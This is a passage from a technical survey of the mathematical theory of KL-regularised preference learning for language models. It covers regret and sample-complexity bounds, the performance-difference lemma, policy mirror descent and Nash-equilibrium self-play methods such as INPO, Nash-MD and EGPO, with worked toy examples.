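With K responses to a single prompt, the squared bonus for a response is of order 1/k after k labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over T rounds, these squares add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about log T, for each response. The older analysis added up the bonuses themselves, which gives 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …, or about 2√T. For a million rounds, the first sum is about 14 and the second about 2,000.

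For general reward classes, the number of responses is far too large, and the eluder dimension takes its place. Define the uncertainty of a response as the largest disagreement between two candidates on it, divided by the square root of a small constant λ plus their total squared disagreement on past data. The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum over T rounds of the squared uncertainty, with each round's contribution capped at 1. It measures how often new responses can surprise a learner who has fitted everything so far. For linear rewards it is about d log T, and KL-UCB's regret is at most of order

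η × (eluder dimension) × log(NT/δ).

The eluder dimension can be large even when log N is small. Suppose there are 1,000 responses and 1,000 candidate rewards, each equal to 1 on a different response and 0 on the others, plus a candidate that is 0 everywhere. Then log N is about 7. Any response the learner has not tried could still be the one with reward 1, so the eluder dimension is about 1,000 over a sufficiently long run.

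Greedy sampling leaves out the bonus and uses the plug-in policy in every round. It can fail badly in ordinary bandit problems, because an unlucky early estimate may stop the learner from ever trying the best response again. A softmax policy samples every response the reference can give at no less than e^(−η) times the reference's rate. Wu and colleagues use this lower bound to prove regret of order log T for greedy sampling. Their regret bound still depends on the eluder dimension and has an extra exponential dependence on η.

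Wang and colleagues then remove the eluder dimension with a short argument. Any two softmax policies with scores between 0 and 1 differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) on any response. All the data from earlier rounds therefore cover the policies relevant to the current round. By their least-squares bound, the mean squared error in round t is at most

72 e^(2η) log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).

Summing over the rounds gives regret of order η e^(2η) log T log(NT/δ). In the example with 1,000 responses, greedy sampling has a smaller bound than KL-UCB when e^(2η) log T is below 1,000. With T = 5,000 rounds, this holds for η below about 2.4. At these values of η, any softmax policy gives only a small probability to a response that the reference almost never gives, so failing to learn that response's reward adds little regret.

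Wu and colleagues tested this trade-off in two simulations, neither with a language model. They used linear models with five-dimensional features, six actions and η = 1. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, they tried bonus coefficients of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. For general preferences, they drew several candidate responses from the current policy and kept the best, which makes the choice somewhat optimistic. Greedy sampling converged at about the same rate as the optimistic methods, but its total regret was slightly higher by the end.

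Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, averaging ten runs of 5,000 rounds each. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate η, but KL-UCB had lower regret at large η. The two studies found different methods better at η = 1, perhaps because of the size of the bonus. A large bonus wastes labels when the reference policy already explores enough.

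The regret bound is also loose at the scale of the experiments. At η = 1, with Wang and colleagues' five candidates and δ = 0.05, their explicit bound for 5,000 rounds is about 156,000. A softmax policy at that temperature can lose at most 0.5 per round, so its regret can't exceed 2,500 even if it learns nothing. The theorem's bound falls below 0.5 per round only after about 700,000 rounds.

### Lower bounds and the two regimes

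No method can improve on the η/ε rate in general. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper proves that, for η above 4 and ε below 1/256, some problems require at least order

min(η log N/ε, log N/ε²)

labels, whether these are ratings or comparisons. Their hard problems are the two-response prompts described earlier, where missing a small reward gap c costs about ηc². Finding the better response takes about 1/c² labels per prompt, so a loss of ε corresponds to η/ε labels per prompt. With S prompts there are 2^S possible answers, so log N is proportional to S, the number of separate questions to settle.

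The two terms in the minimum are equal when ε = 1/η. For ε = 0.01 and η = 10, they are 1,000 log N and 10,000 log N, so the penalty reduces the data needed by a factor of ten. For the same ε and η = 100, the terms are equal and the penalty gives no reduction.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same change of regime in the regret over T rounds for a single prompt with K responses.

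| Range of η | Upper bound (KL-UCB) | Lower bound (any method) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to √(T/K) | ηK log² T | ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| Above √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

The entries omit constants and some logarithms of K and 1/δ. With T/K labels for each response, the learner cannot reliably detect a difference of √(K/T) in reward. If it misses such a difference, it loses about ηK/T per round under strong regularisation and √(K/T) under weak regularisation. The boundary between the two regimes is η = √(T/K), where these losses are equal.

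Ji and colleagues needed a new construction to get the factor K into the lower bound. In the classical hard problem, one of K responses is slightly better than the rest. With a strong penalty and a uniform reference, even the optimal policy gives that response only about 1/K of the time, so failing to identify it barely lowers performance. The new construction instead makes half of the responses slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, so the learner must estimate all of them and its errors add up.

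Learning from fixed data also has two regimes. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* proves that pessimism achieves a loss of order ηSAC*/n under strong regularisation and √(SAC*/n) under weak regularisation, and that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. The second rate includes the number of responses A, whereas the corresponding bound for one prompt without a penalty is only √(C*/n). The difference comes from ties between responses. Suppose three of nine responses are equally good and the reference is uniform. Without a penalty, a policy may always give one of the three, and its probability ratio is 9. The softmax policy approaches an even split among all three as η grows, and its ratio is only 3. A problem with ties can therefore have a small C* and still be hard to learn.

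These rates hide logarithms, which can delay the benefit of the fast regime by a long way. Setting all constants to 1, Ji and colleagues' fast upper bound falls below their slow one when

T > η²K log³ T.

With K = 4 and η = 1, that happens after about 1,600 rounds, although the boundary without logarithms is at 4. With η = 10, the corresponding values are about 1.1 million and 400.

This compares guarantees, and the growth of actual regret may slow earlier. Ji and colleagues ran KL-UCB for a million rounds with four responses, a uniform reference and η equal to 5, 20, 100, 500 or infinity, and recorded the worst regret over a range of reward gaps. Without regularisation, regret grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. For every finite η, growth gradually slowed, and more so at smaller η. The largest finite value, 500, equals √(T/K) here, the value at which, in theory, the penalty only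 just begins to help.

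## Decisions in several steps: the performance-difference lemma

So far a policy has made one choice per prompt. But in a conversation, each reply affects what the user asks next, and even a single answer is a series of token choices. The value of an early choice depends on what the policy does later, so changing the policy in one place changes the value of the earlier choices that lead there.

### States, values and the horizon

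The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the policy observes a state s and picks an action a with probability π(a|s). It then receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). A reward h steps ahead counts γ^h times as much as an immediate one. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the γ in the mean-value bound. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to H = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, H is 100 and the total discounted reward can't exceed 100.

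The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards when π makes every choice. The Q-function gives the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V^π(s′).

Averaging Q^π(s, a) over the policy's own actions gives V^π(s).

The toy case fits this model if answer A begins with "No" and answers B and C both begin with "Yes". The reference policy picks each first token half the time. After "Yes" it continues to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, so A, B and C keep their original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward arrives with the last token, and γ = 1 because the episode is short. Under the reference policy and the true rewards, Q is 0.2 for "No" and 0.66 for "Yes", so the value at the start is 0.43.

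### The lemma and its proof

Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002 that for any two policies π and μ,

V^π(s_0) − V^μ(s_0) = E_π[ Σ_h γ^h (Q^μ(s_h, a_h) − V^μ(s_h)) ].

The bracket on the right is the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than μ's average choice in that state if all later actions follow μ. The lemma sums these advantages along the path π follows.

To prove the lemma, we replace Q^μ(s_h, a_h) with r(s_h, a_h) + γV^μ(s_{h+1}), which has the same expectation. The discounted rewards then sum to V^π(s_0) in expectation. The remaining terms, γ^(h+1) V^μ(s_{h+1}) − γ^h V^μ(s_h), cancel when summed over h, except for −V^μ(s_0).

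In the toy case, let π always answer C and let μ be the reference. Saying "Yes" has an advantage of 0.66 − 0.43 = 0.23, and continuing to C has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.66 = 0.24. Their sum is 0.47, which equals 0.9 − 0.43.

The lemma is exact for any two policies, but only if the states come from π and the Q-values from μ. The reference policy reaches the state after "Yes" only half the time. If we used its state visits instead of π's, the second advantage would count for half as much and the predicted gain would be 0.35. A policy gradient makes this substitution, so it is accurate only for small policy changes.

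### Mirror descent in every state

Policy mirror descent runs the earlier exponential update separately in each state, with the current Q-values as scores:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(αQ^{π_t}(s, a)).

This is the natural policy gradient for a table of softmax parameters. Xiao explains why the update does not depend on how often the policy visits a state. The ordinary gradient multiplies the Q-values in each state by that state's visit frequency, so learning is very slow in states the policy rarely reaches. The natural gradient also multiplies the KL penalty by this frequency, so the two factors cancel.

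The Q-values change from round to round, as the scores in the online-learning problem did. To bound the gap to a comparator policy u, apply the lemma with u first:

V^u(s_0) − V^{π_t}(s_0) = E_u[ Σ_h γ^h G_t(s_h) ],

where G_t(s) is the average of Q^{π_t}(s, a) over u's actions minus its average over π_t's actions. The states on the right come from u, so their distribution is the same in every round. We can therefore fix a state and add up G_t(s) over the rounds. That sum is the regret of exponential weights in that state. For scores between 0 and H, the earlier regret bound becomes

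Σ_t G_t(s) ≤ KL(u‖π_1)/α + αTH²/8,

with the divergence taken in state s. Let D₁ be the average of this divergence over u's states. Their total weight is H, so

Σ_t (V^u(s_0) − V^{π_t}(s_0)) ≤ H(D₁/α + αTH²/8).

With the best constant step size, the average gap after T rounds is at most H²√(D₁/(2T)). If H = 100 and the first policy is uniform over three actions, this bound falls to 1 only after about 55 million rounds.

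When the rewards are fixed and the Q-values exact, a better argument removes the α term. In each state the update satisfies

G_t(s) ≤ [KL(u‖π_t) − KL(u‖π_{t+1})]/α + B_t(s),

where B_t(s) is the amount by which the new policy's average of Q^{π_t}(s, a) exceeds the old policy's. This improvement is never negative. Now apply the lemma again, with π_{t+1} first and s as the starting state. It expresses V^{π_{t+1}}(s) − V^{π_t}(s) as a sum of improvements along the new policy's path, and the first term of that sum is B_t(s) itself. So B_t(s) is no larger than the rise in the value of s. Values stay between 0 and H, so over all rounds these rises total at most H. The divergences cancel as before, leaving

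V^u(s_0) − V^{π_T}(s_0) ≤ (HD₁/α + H²)/T.

The bound holds for the last policy because no update lowers the value. Once α is at least D₁/H, the bound is at most 2H²/T, and 20,000 updates are enough in the same example. The bound depends on the numbers of states and actions only through D₁. Xiao's corresponding bound for projected gradient ascent, where the visit frequencies do not cancel, is proportional to H⁵ and to the number of state-action pairs.

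### Geometric convergence

That argument holds however large the step size α is. As α goes to infinity, the update becomes policy iteration, which switches in every state to the action with the highest current Q-value. Policy iteration converges geometrically, and mirror descent can converge geometrically too if its step size increases over the iterations.

Xiao multiplies the step size by at least 1/γ at every update, which shrinks the gap by a factor of 1 − 1/(HM) each time. The mismatch coefficient M is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's discounted visit frequency for a state and the probability of starting there. M appears because the new policy's improvement depends on the states the new policy visits, while the gap depends on the states the optimal policy visits. M equals 1 if episodes start from the optimal policy's long-run distribution of states, but it can be as large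 as the number of states.

Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, remove M by not using the performance-difference lemma at all. They follow the largest gap over all states. For any action, the current Q-value falls short of the optimal one by at most γ times the largest gap in value, because the immediate reward is the same and only the discounted future differs. If the step is large enough, the next policy picks almost the best action according to the current Q-values, so

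largest gap at t + 1 ≤ γ × (largest gap at t) + c_t,

where c_t is as small as the step size makes it. The step must be at least the divergence from the greedy policy to the current one, divided by c_t. It therefore adapts to the current policy.

| Objective | Step size | Guaranteed gap after T exact updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Any constant α | (HD₁/α + H²)/T |
| Reward only | Grows by 1/γ per update | about 2H(1 − 1/(HM))^T |
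| Reward only | Adaptive, as above | about 2Hγ^T |
| Reward minus KL penalty | Any constant α | Geometric, to the penalised optimum |

With H = 100, the third row reaches a gap of 1 in about 530 updates. The second row also takes about 530 if M = 1, but about 26,500 if M = 50, which is more than the first row takes. All four rows assume exact Q-values, a separate set of probabilities for every state, and a starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability.

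Johnson and colleagues also construct problems with 2n + 1 states in which the gap after k updates is at least γ^k/2 times the initial gap, for every k below n and every choice of step sizes. The limit on k is unavoidable because policy iteration finds an exact optimum after finitely many updates.

Even a constant step size eventually gives geometric convergence. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, show that the softmax update's error eventually shrinks by a factor of roughly exp(−αΔ) per update, where Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and a worse one. They also prove that the policy converges to a single optimal policy even when several are tied, which does not follow from convergence of the value. The Euclidean version reaches an exact optimum after finitely many updates. For softmax, the slower 1/T bound therefore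 describes the early updates, and it matters most when Δ is tiny.

Large steps work better with exact Q-values than with estimated ones. They produce a policy that nearly always takes the apparently best action, which loses the benefit of averaging errors over many small steps. The policy also soon leaves the region where a KL penalty was meant to keep it.

### Errors in Q and unfamiliar states

If the update uses Q^{π_t} + e_t, each round adds a term to the regret bound:

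E_u[ Σ_h γ^h (E_{π_t}[e_t(s_h, a)] − E_u[e_t(s_h, a)]) ].

The inner averages are over the two policies' actions in the same state, so an error that is the same for every action in that state cancels. If no error exceeds τ in magnitude, the errors add at most 2Hτ to the average gap.

Usually, however, the developer knows only the average error on states that the learner visits. Suppose the learner reaches some state once in a thousand episodes and the comparator reaches it every time. An error of 0.2 there adds 0.0002 to the error measured on the learner's data, but up to 0.2 to the bound. The coverage problem therefore applies to states as well as responses.

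For growing step sizes, Xiao proves that the last policy's gap settles below 4H²Mτ. With H = 100, M = 1 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 400, four times the largest possible value. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 would require every Q-value to be accurate to within 0.000025. With a constant step size, the same error τ in the Q-values adds only 2 to the bound on the average policy's gap.

These error factors make mirror descent appear to need many samples. Johnson and colleagues estimate each Q-value from repeated simulated trajectories and need on the order of SA·H⁸/ε² samples for S states and A actions, while the best possible order is SA·H³/ε². Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning*, list later methods that reduce the power of H to 7. Their own method keeps the 1/ε² rate while learning from a single continuing trajectory, without being able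 to restart the simulator from any chosen state. Several of the methods they survey achieve a 1/ε rate when the objective is regularised.

### The identity under a KL penalty

Now subtract (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward in every state the policy visits, and let V and Q include these penalties. The optimal policy is a softmax in each state, with the optimal Q-values as scores:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(ηQ*(s, a)), V*(s) = (1/η) log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(ηQ*(s, a)).

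For any policy π,

V*(s_0) − V^π(s_0) = (1/η) E_π[ Σ_h γ^h KL(π(·|s_h)‖π*(·|s_h)) ].

The proof applies the one-step identity in each state. With Q* as the score, π's average score minus its penalty is V*(s_h) minus (1/η) times its divergence from π*. Writing Q* as the reward plus the discounted next value gives

V*(s_h) − γE[V*(s_{h+1})] = E[r] − penalty + (1/η) KL(π‖π*),

where everything is conditional on s_h. Multiplying by γ^h and summing cancels all the values except V*(s_0) on the left. The rewards and penalties on the right add up to V^π(s_0).

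The toy plug-in policy starts with "Yes" 64.1% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the optimal policy. Its divergence is 0.0193 at the first token and 0.0199 after "Yes". The second divergence has weight 0.641 because the plug-in policy reaches that point 64.1% of the time. Halving the weighted sum gives the same loss as before, 0.0160, and the first token contributes 0.0097 of it. Weighting the second divergence by the optimal policy's visits would incorrectly give 0.0169.

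The mirror-descent proof used the learner's Q-values in the comparator's states, while the regularised identity uses the optimal Q-values in the learner's states. A developer can't fully observe either combination. For the first, the developer can estimate the learner's Q-values, but not in states that only a better policy would reach. For the second, the developer can sample the learner's states but doesn't know π*.

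The identity also implies that mistakes in states a policy never reaches add nothing to its loss. A policy that always outputs "No" never reaches the state after "Yes", so its behaviour there has no effect on its loss. Its loss of 0.656 comes entirely from the first token.

### Learning the transitions: from H⁴ to H³

Suppose the rewards are known and the transitions are not. A simulator, which theorists call a generative model, returns N random next states for each of K state-action pairs. The plug-in method estimates the transitions from these samples and computes the softmax-optimal policy for the estimated process. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Liu determined how many samples this method needs.

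Let f = Q̂* − Q* be the error in the estimated optimal Q-function. By the identity, the loss is a sum of KL divergences along the learner's path. By the one-step quadratic bound, each divergence contributes about η/2 times the variance of f across the learner's actions to the loss. The largest error in Q is of order √(H³/N), ignoring logarithms. Replacing the variance with the square of this error at each of about H steps gives a loss of order ηH⁴/N.

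This counts the same uncertainty many times. In the two-token case, the learned reward's error has a variance of 0.0156 under the plug-in policy, of which 0.0092 comes from the choice of first token and 0.0064 from the choice of second token. A bound that includes the full 0.0156 at both tokens counts each part twice.

Liu makes the argument precise for long paths. The error in Q satisfies its own Bellman equation,

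f(s, a) = ξ(s, a) + γE[g(s′)],

where ξ is the error from the samples at that one pair and g is the error in the estimated value V̂*. Follow the learner and record two surprises at each step: how far f for the chosen action differs from its average over actions, and how far g at the new state differs from its expectation. Each surprise has mean zero given the past. Such a sequence is a martingale difference sequence, and the variance of its sum equals the sum of the variances. With discounting, the surprises add up to the total noise Σ_h γ^h ξ(s_h, a_h) along the path minus the mean of that noise, apart from a term from the learner's KL losses that is smaller once N is large. A variance is never larger than the corresponding mean square, so

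sum of the variances across actions ≲ E[(Σ_h γ^h ξ(s_h, a_h))²] ≤ H · E[Σ_h γ^h ξ(s_h, a_h)²].

The last expectation is of order H²/N rather than H³/N. The variance of ξ at a pair is 1/N times the variance of the next state's value. These next-state variances add up to at most order H² along a path, because their sum is the variance of a total of order H. Multiplying by the remaining factor of H and by η gives a loss of order ηH³/N.

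When η is very large the quadratic bound is no use, and the loss is of order √(H³/N). The total number of samples for a loss of ε is therefore of order

KH³ / (ε max(ε, 1/η)),

plus a start-up cost of order KH. For ε below 1/η this is ηKH³/ε. For larger ε it is KH³/ε², the same as without a penalty. The change of regime at ε = 1/η is the one found for single-step problems.

The table compares the orders for K = 1,000, H = 20, η = 10 and ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms.

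| Analysis | Order | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fast rate, by mirror descent | ηKH⁵/ε | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| Worst error charged at every step | ηKH⁴/ε | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Slow rate | KH³/ε² | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Martingale identity | ηKH³/ε | 8 × 10⁹ |

The bound here is ten times tighter than the best earlier guarantee. That guarantee is the slow rate, which was already tighter than the older fast rates. The new bound doesn't depend on the reference policy, because the simulator samples every pair equally often. Learners without a simulator can't count on such even sampling, and the best fast rates that Liu lists for those settings grow like H⁵ for online learning and H⁷ for fixed data.

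No algorithm can do better in general, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier results. In the hard example, a decision leads to one of two loops, each giving a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it. The chance of leaving is about 1/H per step and differs slightly between the loops. After N samples of each, a difference smaller than about 1/√(HN) is undetectable. Changing the chance of leaving by δ changes the loop's value by about H²δ, so the undetectable difference in value is of order √(H³/N). The decision is then between two options whose values differ by that much, as in the two-response example for the one-step bound. The lower bound stops applying when the penalty is extremely strong, because the reference policy is then close to the best value without any data. Its loss is at most ηH³/8, which equals 1 when H = 20 and η = 0.001.

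Liu's simulations use this example with H = 40 and several temperatures. For N up to about η²H³, the worst-case loss fell as N^(−0.53), and well beyond that point it fell as N^(−1.01). In a second test, with η = 1 and H between 20 and 320, the loss multiplied by N grew as H^3.02, which rules out the naive H⁴ scaling for this example. On random problems with ten and twenty states, the exact constant was several orders of magnitude below the worst case.

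The third power of H comes from returning to the same poorly estimated state. The process visits a loop about H times, and the same estimation error enters the value each time. When Liu replaced each loop with a chain of distinct states, the growth fell to about H². Noisy state-action pairs that the optimal policy revisits should also get more than an equal share of the samples. Allocating samples by influence cut the loss by a factor of up to 2.57 in the simulations, but the ideal allocation depends on the unknown transitions, so a learner would first have to estimate it.

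### A response as a sequence of tokens

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. Transitions are known and deterministic, and no state recurs within a response. The developer therefore doesn't have to learn the transitions, and the sampling noise in Liu's analysis vanishes, but the score still has to be learned. A table over states would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prefixes.

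Common training code puts the reward for the whole response on the last token and subtracts the KL penalty at each token, so the expected total equals the original objective J. This equality requires γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the reward for a 500-token response would be discounted to less than 1% of its value at the first token, and training would favour short answers.

The optimal whole-response policy also splits exactly into token choices:

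π_f(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(ηV*(s′)), where V*(s′) = (1/η) log E_ref[exp(ηf) | s′]

and s′ is the text after adding token a. In the toy case with η = 2, V* after "Yes" is 0.699. This is higher than the reference's average of 0.66, because the optimal policy will go on to favour C. The policy says "Yes" with probability 0.731 and then continues to C with probability 0.597. The product is 0.437, as in the single-choice calculation.

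A token-level mirror-descent step gives a slightly different result from the whole-response step because it uses the current policy's Q-values, which are calculated as if later choices stay the same. For one step of size 2 from the reference, the Q-value of "Yes" is 0.66 and the probability of C rises to 0.427, compared with 0.437 under the whole-response step. With a step size of 0.1, the two methods agree to within 0.0001 on every answer. For small steps, the log-probability of a response changes by α times the sum of its token advantages. The terms in that sum cancel as in the performance-difference lemma, leaving the response's score minus the current average score, as in the whole-response update.

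Repeating the token-level step removes the difference. Suppose each update sets the policy to the softmax of the current penalised Q-values, again with η = 2. The first update makes the choice after "Yes" optimal. In the second, "Yes" therefore has a score of 0.699, and the choice of first token becomes optimal too. A response of n tokens needs at most n updates, because each update extends the correct values back by one token. The whole-response update needs only one step, but it has to reweight every possible response.

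Zhong and colleagues argue that a single reward at the end makes learning needlessly hard, and they take token-level rewards from a model π trained by direct preference optimisation. The natural choice of reward is the log ratio (1/η) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). If π is exactly optimal for the score, this equals the token's advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). In the toy case, "Yes" gets a reward of 0.190 and continuing to C adds 0.201. The total of 0.390 is C's reward minus the constant 0.510. Such rewards give credit earlier without changing the optimal policy.

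In their experiments, the method beat standard training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. It also matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. The gain could reflect easier optimisation or a difference between the two learned scores. The exact theory predicts neither, because it takes the score as given and assumes every update is perfect.

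Whole-response and step-by-step reweighting no longer match when transitions are random, as they are when a user or a tool replies. In a simplified version of an example from Liu, one action gives a reward of 20 with probability 1 in 22,000 and otherwise nothing, a second always gives 5, the reference picks each half the time, and η = 1. Reweighting whole trajectories by exp(reward), as the Bayesian reading suggests, gives the first action a probability of 99.3%, because the rare trajectory with reward 20 has an enormous weight. The policy that maximises J cannot change the chance of getting that reward and picks the first action only 0.7% of the time. The reweighted distribution is also far harder to learn. Liu proves that estimating it can take a number of samples exponential in ηH, since the answer depends on whether a very rare, very large reward exists.

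## Preferences without a reward: best responses and equilibrium

If preferences form a cycle, no reward can reproduce them, but every response still has some probability of beating a given opponent. Suppose the opponent draws its responses from a policy π′, and let

P(y, π′) = Σ_y′ π′(y′) P(y beats y′).

With π′ fixed, this is an ordinary score between 0 and 1. The policy with the highest average win probability, after subtracting the KL penalty, is therefore

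BR(π′)(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(ηP(y, π′)).

This is the softmax best response to π′. In the toy case, with η = 2, the true Bradley-Terry probabilities and the reference as opponent, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.443, 0.308 and 0.249. Using the true rewards as the score gave 0.269, 0.294 and 0.437. The policy now moves less from the reference because a reward difference of 0.1 changes a fairly even win probability by only about 0.025. Getting close to the reward-based policy requires η of about 8.

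A policy tuned to beat one opponent may lose to another. The usual remedy is to let the opponent adapt too, which turns training into a game.

### A policy that is its own best response

Let P(π, π′) be the probability that a draw from π beats a draw from π′. The penalised game has the value

J(π, π′) = P(π, π′) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π′‖π_ref).

The first player chooses π to raise J, and the second chooses π′ to lower it. The two win probabilities for any pair of responses sum to 1, so swapping their policies turns J into 1 − J, and both players face the same problem. When they use the same policy, J is ½.

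In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If both play π*, it must be the best response to itself:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(ηP(y, π*)).

This is the softmax policy again, except that its score depends on the policy itself. The score still lies between 0 and 1, so Wu and colleagues can also apply the earlier bound on the likelihood ratio, a factor of exp(η), to the equilibrium.

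With finitely many responses, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution, because the best response changes continuously with the opponent. There is also only one. Suppose π and ρ both solve the equation, and let v = π − ρ. Taking logarithms of the two equations, subtracting them and summing with weights v(y) gives

KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = η Σ_{y,y′} v(y) P(y beats y′) v(y′).

Swapping y and y′ leaves the double sum unchanged. Since P(y beats y′) and P(y′ beats y) sum to 1, the double sum is half of (Σ_y v(y))². The entries of v sum to zero, so the double sum is zero. Both divergences are therefore zero, and the two policies are the same.

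In the toy case, the equilibrium at η = 2 agrees to three decimal places with the best response to the reference. The win probabilities are almost exactly differences between fixed scores, so the best response hardly depends on the opponent. With cyclic preferences, it can depend strongly on the opponent.

### A cycle with certain wins

Suppose there are three responses, where response 2 always beats response 1, 1 always beats 3, and 3 always beats 2, and the reference policy is uniform. The uniform policy is then the equilibrium for every η, because each response beats it half the time.

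An obvious way to find an equilibrium is to replace the policy repeatedly by its best response. To see whether this works, start with probabilities 1/3 + δ(y) for small deviations δ. The probability that response 1 beats this policy is ½ + ½(δ(3) − δ(2)), so after one best response the deviation of response 1 is approximately

(η/6)(δ(3) − δ(2)),

and the other two follow the same pattern around the cycle. Because the deviations sum to zero, the squares of these differences add up to three times the squares of the deviations. Each step therefore multiplies the length of the deviation by η√3/6, or η/3.46, and turns it through a right angle. Small deviations die out only if η is below about 3.46.

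At η = 10 they grow 2.89-fold per step. Starting from probabilities of 0.35, 0.325 and 0.325, the policy gives response 1 with 96% probability after four steps. It then switches to response 2, then 3, then 1 again, giving each with about 99% probability. Each new policy almost always beats the previous one and loses to the next.

Wu and colleagues computed equilibria this way in simulations with η = 1, 2 and 3, all below the threshold, and reported that the iteration converged. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove a general condition for convergence. It depends on the largest error that remains when η(P − ½) is fitted as closely as possible by a difference between two rewards. If this error is below 1, each best response multiplies the total-variation distance to the equilibrium by at most the error. The error is at most η/2, so repeated best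 responses converge for every preference model when η is below 2. In the toy case it is at most 0.005η, so the guarantee holds for η up to about 200.

The mirror-descent step with penalties for leaving both the reference and the last policy is much more stable. In the cycle, it keeps a fraction 1 − α/η of the deviation and adds a part of relative size α/3.46 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the length changes by a factor of

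√((1 − α/η)² + α²/12).

With η = 10 and α = 1 this is 0.945, so the deviation halves about every 12 updates. The updates converge for any α below 2.14, and 1 is close to the best choice. At η = 100 the limit drops to 0.24, and even with the best constant α, halving the deviation takes about 1,160 updates.

### Average policies and last policies

Without the pull toward the reference, the factor is √(1 + α²/12), which is greater than 1 for every step size. Plain mirror descent therefore spirals away from the equilibrium, but the average of its policies still approaches an equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

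The earlier regret bound proves this. Let f_t(y) = P(y, π_t), so that each policy plays against itself and has an average score of exactly ½. A comparator u then has regret Σ_t (P(u, π_t) − ½). The average of P(u, π_t) over the rounds is P(u, π̄), where π̄ is the average policy, so with the best step size

P(u, π̄) ≤ ½ + √(K/(2T)), where K = KL(u‖π_1).

With three responses and a uniform start, no policy beats the average of 1,000 rounds more than 52.3% of the time.

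To use an average policy, a developer must store every model and pick one at random for each answer. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive for large language models. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, a guarantee for the final policy alone.

The pull to the reference makes such guarantees possible, but with a constant step size, the general bound for the two-penalty update guarantees only that the policy gets near the equilibrium. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) removes the leftover error with shrinking steps, α_t = 2η/(t + 2). In its setting, with payoffs between −1 and 1, the two players' final policies have a total KL divergence from the equilibrium of at most 16η²/(T + 1). The constants are far from practical. At η = 10, the paper's bound on the remaining optimisation error falls to 0.01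 only after about 576 million updates, whereas in the cycle, a constant step of 1 cuts a small deviation to 1% of its size in 82 updates.

### Self-play methods compared

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) uses the two-penalty step unchanged. It fits the new policy by a squared loss on pairs of responses, which avoids estimating a win rate for each response. Other published methods modify the step. Nash-MD, the original method of Munos and colleagues, computes the score against a geometric mixture of the latest policy and the reference. EGPO, the extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues, first takes a trial step, then returns to the starting policy and repeats the step using scores against the trial policy, so the learner responds to a prediction of its opponent's next policy. Optimistic mirror descent makes a similar correction without a trial step by extrapolating from the last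 two scores, for example with 2f_t − f_{t−1}.

Zhou and colleagues collect the published guarantees. The last column below adds the factor by which each update shrinks a small deviation in the cycle when η = 10, α = 1 and both penalties apply.

| Method | Published guarantee | Factor in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Last policy, error of order 1/T, if the policies stay near the reference | 0.945 |
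| Nash-MD | Last policy, error of order 1/T; a constant step leaves some error | 0.937 |
| Extragradient (EGPO) | Last policy, error of order (1 − α/η)^T | 0.857 |
| Optimistic (ONPO) | Average policy, about 1/ε updates for the game without a penalty | 0.835 |

Each extragradient update evaluates the scores twice, so it takes about as much computation as two updates of the other methods, but it still converges faster than INPO and Nash-MD for the same computation. It can also use larger steps. At α = 2, it multiplies a deviation by 0.657 per update, while the ordinary step barely converges, with a factor of 0.987. With no KL penalty and α = 1, it still shrinks a deviation by a factor of 0.961 per update, while plain mirror descent enlarges it by a factor of 1.041.

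EGPO's guarantee allows for noisy win rates. The noise doesn't change the rate of convergence, but it adds an error proportional to its variance. For the game without a penalty, EGPO needs about 1/ε updates, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary online mirror descent.

Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified INPO's assumption that the policy stays near the reference. For exact updates, the assumption follows from the softmax form, which keeps every likelihood ratio within exp(η). Neural network training only approximates these updates, so this argument does not apply to it.

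In language-model experiments with equal numbers of training epochs, EGPO outperformed the baselines in head-to-head comparisons judged by the same preference model that defined the task.

### How good is a learned equilibrium?

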